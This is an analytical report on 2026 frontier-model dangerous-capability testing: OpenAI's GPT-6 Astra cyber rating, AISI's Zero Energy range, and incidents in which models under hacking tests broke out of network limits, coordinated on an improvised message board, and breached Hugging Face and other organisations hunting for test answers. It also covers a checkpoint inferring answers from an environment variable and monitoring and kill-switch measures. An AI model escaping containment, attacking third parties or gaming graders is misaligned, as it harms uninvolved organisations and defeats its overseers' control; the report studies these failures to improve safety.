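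On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws. In another test, Astra attacked a widely used browser while experts supervised but gave it no ideas. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official version.

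OpenAI released the model on 3 September, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities. The table compares Astra with Sol on tests from OpenAI, AISI, SecureBio and Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports gains at every difficulty level of the firm's FrontierCyber test except the hardest, on which neither model solved anything.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
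|---|---|---|
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy: AISI's simulated company network | No successful runs | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Predicting results in virus engineering (correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
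| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |

OpenAI had 27 days between the announcement and the release, which was enough to strengthen its safeguards and delay parts of the model's development. The testing succeeded as a check before release, but was much less successful as a warning that the capability was approaching. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against Critical models during development, and by the time the company raised the alarm, the checkpoint it had tested may already have been Critical. Some of the work under way on Astra did not meet the security requirements that OpenAI then introduced.

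OpenAI's announcement did not identify the checkpoint that triggered the alarm or give the date of the previous full test. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the model had grown between the two, or whether an earlier test would have caught it below the threshold.

OpenAI also seems to have received this warning without targeted fine-tuning. The system card describes prompting and scaffolding, and mentions fine-tuning only as one of the methods that might elicit more capability than OpenAI observed. Prompting and scaffolding were enough to justify the rating in the end. Targeted fine-tuning of an earlier checkpoint might have given the company more notice, but OpenAI has published no experiment that would settle this.

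OpenAI imposed the restrictions because it could not rule out a Critical rating, which it confirmed 25 days later. If it had waited for confirmation, staff would have spent most of August working on a Critical model under weaker controls.

### An outside test three months later

On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest network it had built. AISI had deliberately put a route to the goal in its earlier networks but not in this one, so a model had to find its own. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

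The test was easier than AISI intended because a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security staff, that some standard Windows protections were off, and that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The result is strong evidence of a large jump from Sol to Astra under the same conditions, but weaker evidence that Astra could break into a well-defended company.

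AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI's wider forecasts were also too low, even though it kept raising them during the year. AISI specialises in measuring these abilities and still underestimated them, so developers should probably not rely on their own forecasts to make up for a narrow buffer.

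A test with only two outcomes gives especially poor warning. Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, then Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and no intermediate result suggested that a solution was close. AISI scored The Last Ones in more detail by dividing the attack into 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed 16 steps on average, so progress was visible before Mythos Preview averaged 22 and sometimes finished. Hillebrandt had warned in 2023 that a test without partial credit can make gradual improvement look sudden. A developer that wants early warning of a capability should therefore record how far its models get, as well as whether they succeed.

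### Domains without good tests

Astra improved very unevenly. It broke ten times as many targets as Sol in OpenAI's internal hacking test, but its scores on the two biology tests in the table hardly changed. It did improve elsewhere in biology. For example, its helpful-only version reached 83% of the original models' performance on a SecureBio test of rebuilding published biological AI models, compared with 69% for Sol. A developer that had tested only knowledge of pathogens would have seen almost no difference between the two models. A single growth factor can't describe these changes, so a testing schedule that is safe for one danger may be too slow for another.

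The main developers do not all cover the same dangers. OpenAI assessed Astra in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It had also tracked persuasion under its 2023 framework, but dropped that category in 2025. At the same time, it moved nuclear and radiological threats, autonomous replication, and sandbagging to a list of research areas, which have no formal capability thresholds.

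Google DeepMind, by contrast, now covers persuasion through a domain for harmful manipulation. Its Gemini 3 Pro report has four domains, but they don't include autonomy, which was one of the company's original four in 2024. The company does have an exploratory approach to misalignment. The second version of Anthropic's policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate.

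A company has reasonable grounds for concentrating on a few domains. Good tests take months to build, and it can monitor some harms, such as influence campaigns, while people use its product. But it can't monitor how people use a stolen copy, and it can't measure how fast an ability is growing if it has stopped testing for it. A short automated test of each omitted danger would at least show whether the reason for leaving it out still holds.

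A company's tests may also leave gaps within the domains they cover. OpenAI rates biological and chemical capability together but uses biology tests as indicators for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. If a model improved only at chemical weapons, those tests might miss the improvement.

Developers also have to replace tests that have become too easy. For Astra, OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag puzzles and another hacking test for this reason. It also retired two biology tests. In one, some checkpoints had used the name of a variable in the test environment to infer how many correct answers to look for. These decisions were sensible, but each replacement interrupts the trend that an early warning relies on. OpenAI described its new thresholds for severe biological threats as preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The company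 could run the old and new tests side by side for a while, as it did when it reported the retired biology tests one last time.

Testing each ability separately can also miss dangers that depend on several at once. Bova and colleagues point out that abilities may be more dangerous in combination than each is alone at the same level. For example, a model that can break into a laboratory's computers and also understands the research stored on them may pose a risk that neither a hacking score nor a biology score captures. Long tests that combine different kinds of work would help, but there are far too many possible combinations to test them all.

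### Models that escape a full assessment

A model can be used internally for months before Google DeepMind's rules require a full assessment, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover internal models only in certain cases. Yet internal models are often the strongest a company has. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's evidence when it studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 included scores for three internal models that were better than any public one. Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. An outsider who relied on public releases to decide how often companies should test would therefore have chosen too long an interval.

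Developers may also miss dangerous capabilities in smaller, cheaper models if they test them less thoroughly. Size and price are poor guides to danger, since the cheaper version of GPT-6.2 was better at attacking the Chrome browser than OpenAI's previous flagship. A better rule would exempt a model from full testing only after it had scored well below an already assessed model on the dangerous tasks themselves.

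It is harder to define when a modified product needs a new test. On 22 September, OpenAI added appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. A week later it added one for dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. A rule based on training compute might not require a new test for dots because they use an existing model, even though running for long periods with tools could make a model more capable. OpenAI's experts had let Astra coordinate up to 64 subagents when it attacked the browser, and a test of a single agent would not reproduce that set-up.

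In cybersecurity, cost is a weak reason not to test internal checkpoints, smaller models and new agent products. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, but a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a developer that already has such a test can afford to run it several times on each of them. This is harder in biology, where some of the most informative tests still need experts to spend days working with the model or judging its answers.

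## The costs and dangers of testing for the worst case

The AI Security Institute disabled the safeguards on both Astra models for the Zero Energy test to find out how far the models could get. Testers often do this to measure a model's best performance, but it is safe only while the simulated network stays separate from real ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had broken into other organisations' computers. Critics of worst-case testing can therefore object that the testing itself can do harm, however accurate the results are.

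### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

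Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never planned to release, on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. To estimate the most the models could do, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the classifiers that block such requests in its products. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access, only a service for installing software packages.

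On 8 July, agents running the prototype got past this restriction and went looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions.

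Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used exposed accounts on four other services. One account belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal told Axios that the customer had left a system open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was never compromised (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The agents later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

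None of this improved the agents' scores. Most already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intrusion. It tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead.

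OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident, and linked the two the next day. It had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

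The test could not have served its purpose with every safeguard on. OpenAI later found that the system prompt and software around a model in ChatGPT can make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, but someone who stole the weights would use neither. A system that watches a model and alerts staff, however, does not lower the model's score. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not these evaluations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through its newer monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay favors the monitors, since OpenAI had improved them with this incident in mind. Even so, monitoring the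 evaluations would probably have let OpenAI measure the same ability with much less danger to others.

### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, which turned up three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All three happened in test environments built by the security firm Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access.

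Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

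The company later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

The connection was open all along, so these models had not broken out of a sandbox. Anthropic had switched off its misuse classifiers and monitoring for the tests but had left the models' safety training in place, so they were not helpful-only versions either. That training is therefore not enough to contain a model during a hacking test.

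At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Making the surroundings look more real barely changed what the model did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may overstate how often they would act this way on a real network.

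Outside testers have had similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mythos 5 took most of these actions. In this case the institute had deliberately provided internet access, but OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use it. The institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

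### What OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI slowed its work considerably over the following weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face intrusion. It also slowed because Astra, which had played no part in the intrusion, might be rated Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The table groups the measures by the reasons OpenAI gave, mainly in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

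| Reason | Measures |
|---|---|
| The Hugging Face incident | An immediate pause in research runs where frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet; the prototype's weights encrypted and closed to researchers; monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The Astra finding | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, even outside training and evaluation; the strictest isolation for work on Astra; a pause in Astra work that fell short of this |
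| Both, along with rapid progress in OpenAI's research | A two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned reinforcement learning run held back while smaller ones tested behaviour and safeguards |

A significant number of Astra and cybersecurity workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The largest run was still on hold on 26 August.

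Only some of this delay counts against worst-case testing. The Astra restrictions are the kind of response early-warning evaluations are meant to produce, because a test found a possible danger and the company tightened its safeguards before release. The pause straight after the Hugging Face incident resulted from careless testing. OpenAI gave both reasons for the two-week pause, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it was due to each.

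OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. An evaluation that takes 1,000 chip-hours would need about 200 more for monitoring. That is a modest addition for a short test, but reinforcement learning involves a huge number of attempts, and a developer that fine-tunes a model for each danger needs the extra compute during the fine-tuning as well as the test.

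### The September breach and the November rules

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got onto the internet, this time during ordinary training on a search task. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot through it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This was much less serious than the July incident, but it contradicted OpenAI's safety case for the run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

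Only the second assumption held. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. In July, that would have been well within the time available, but an agent that already had working credentials could do a lot of harm before anyone intervened.

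OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. OpenAI also abandoned further training of the model involved, although the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

In November the company introduced a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations, must now have an approved safety case (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*).

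Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set rules for three stages of a model's development and use. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it goes to customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. During frontier training it gets no live internet access, and OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of the research environment, to test whether the isolation still works against current capabilities. Oversight is the weakest part of the rules, because the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which leaves open how often it will.

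These rules create a problem for early-warning evaluations because the developer must get approval for its argument that a test is safe before the test has shown what the model can do. The sensible solution is to start with tests that give the model no tools, and to plan containment for a model much more capable than the last one tested. Testing in stages this way protects the rest of the world as well as saving effort.

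### Staff time and lost warning

Worst-case testing already needed experts to write hard tasks, build scaffolding and read transcripts. It now also needs security engineers to isolate each environment and people on call to answer alerts. At OpenAI, responders must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements are a reasonable response to what happened, but they could exclude smaller evaluators that can't afford the security, even though outside testing is one of the few checks on a company's own results.

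Accidents can also interrupt the evaluations that provide early warning. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and OpenAI's September halt covered evaluations too. A short gap does little harm, because at the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete grows by only about 7% in 11 days. A gap of several months would be dangerous if training continued, so a developer that suspends its tests for that long should suspend training as well.

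### The fine-tuned copy

Targeted fine-tuning produces a model that is more dangerous than the one the developer will release. How much this matters depends on what a thief would gain by stealing that copy instead of the ordinary weights. A state with its own experts and chips would save some time. A criminal group that couldn't assemble the training data would gain much more, because the developer has already done that work. The data and training recipe need the same protection as the weights, since someone who had them could repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

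Securing the fine-tuned copy matters most when the developer publishes the original model. Anyone can download gpt-oss, so the only things left to steal are the version OpenAI trained to be as harmful as possible and the material used to train it. But the biology training added so little that a helpful-only version was nearly as dangerous. Developers that avoid targeted fine-tuning usually still make helpful-only models, so they have much the same security problem, though they only need to guard one copy instead of one for each danger.

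A developer can delete the fine-tuned copy after recording the scores, but then it can't rerun the test when someone finds a better elicitation method, and outside auditors can't check the result. It could instead lock the copy away until the next full assessment. OpenAI did this with the prototype after July, though to contain a model that had already caused harm. Keeping an encrypted copy seems worth the risk when a model is close to a capability threshold, but deletion is better when it is far below, since the developer can easily repeat the training.

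The risk also depends on the type of fine-tuning. OpenAI found that one of the training runs that produced the prototype had reinforced attempts to probe the limits of the environment, and that these attempts became more common over the run. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks could teach the same habit if its grader rewards cheating. It also puts a model through many more attempts than a single test does, and each is another chance to escape. Training on demonstrations avoids most of these risks because the model only imitates finished solutions and doesn't act in the environment.

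### How the replies hold up

Supporters of worst-case testing reply that isolation makes it safe, and Anthropic's cases partly support them. The company believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended, and checking every connection beforehand might have been enough to prevent them. OpenAI's environment, by contrast, had real restrictions, and the agents got around them using previously unknown software flaws, the skill that ExploitGym measures. Testers can rely less on such restrictions when a model is better at hacking. The September breach happened even after OpenAI had strengthened them. Isolation remains necessary, but the July and September incidents support OpenAI's later view that sandboxes shouldn't be the only protection.

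In biology, by contrast, a model that answers questions about laboratory faults without tools cannot attack anyone's computers, however well testers have elicited its knowledge. The main danger is that someone will steal the weights or that the model's answers will leak. If the model needs a browser or a command line for the test, as many agents do, testers again have to prevent it from attacking other computers.

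Using proxy tasks instead of real attacks makes a test safer only if testers also limit what the model can reach. Both companies were already using proxies, ExploitGym and Irregular's puzzles, and the models attacked real targets anyway when they couldn't solve them. Testers could also remove tasks that may have no solution, reward a model for stopping, or limit how long it can work, since OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning accounted for most of the July activity. But testers need very hard tasks and long working times to detect a capability near a threshold, so each of these limits makes a false negative more likely. Telling the model exactly which systems it may attack barely reduces the test's accuracy. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation, though Mythos 5 shows that clear instructions won't stop every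 model.

These incidents provide little evidence for or against small training budgets. A limited budget should make the fine-tuned copy less dangerous and reduce the number of risky training attempts. But neither company has attributed its incidents to fine-tuning for a test. The prototype's general training, reduced refusals and very long working time were enough, so neither limiting the fine-tuning budget nor skipping targeted fine-tuning altogether would have protected Hugging Face.

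The broadest reply is that discovering a danger in a sealed test is better than discovering it after release. Astra's evaluations support this, but the July incident fits the argument badly, since the test was not sealed and the prototype was never going to be released. Hugging Face suffered the consequences of an experiment it had not agreed to, as did the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. If that is right, declining to test would only have delayed the discovery until someone with worse intentions made it, but that would not excuse running the test without the monitors OpenAI already had.
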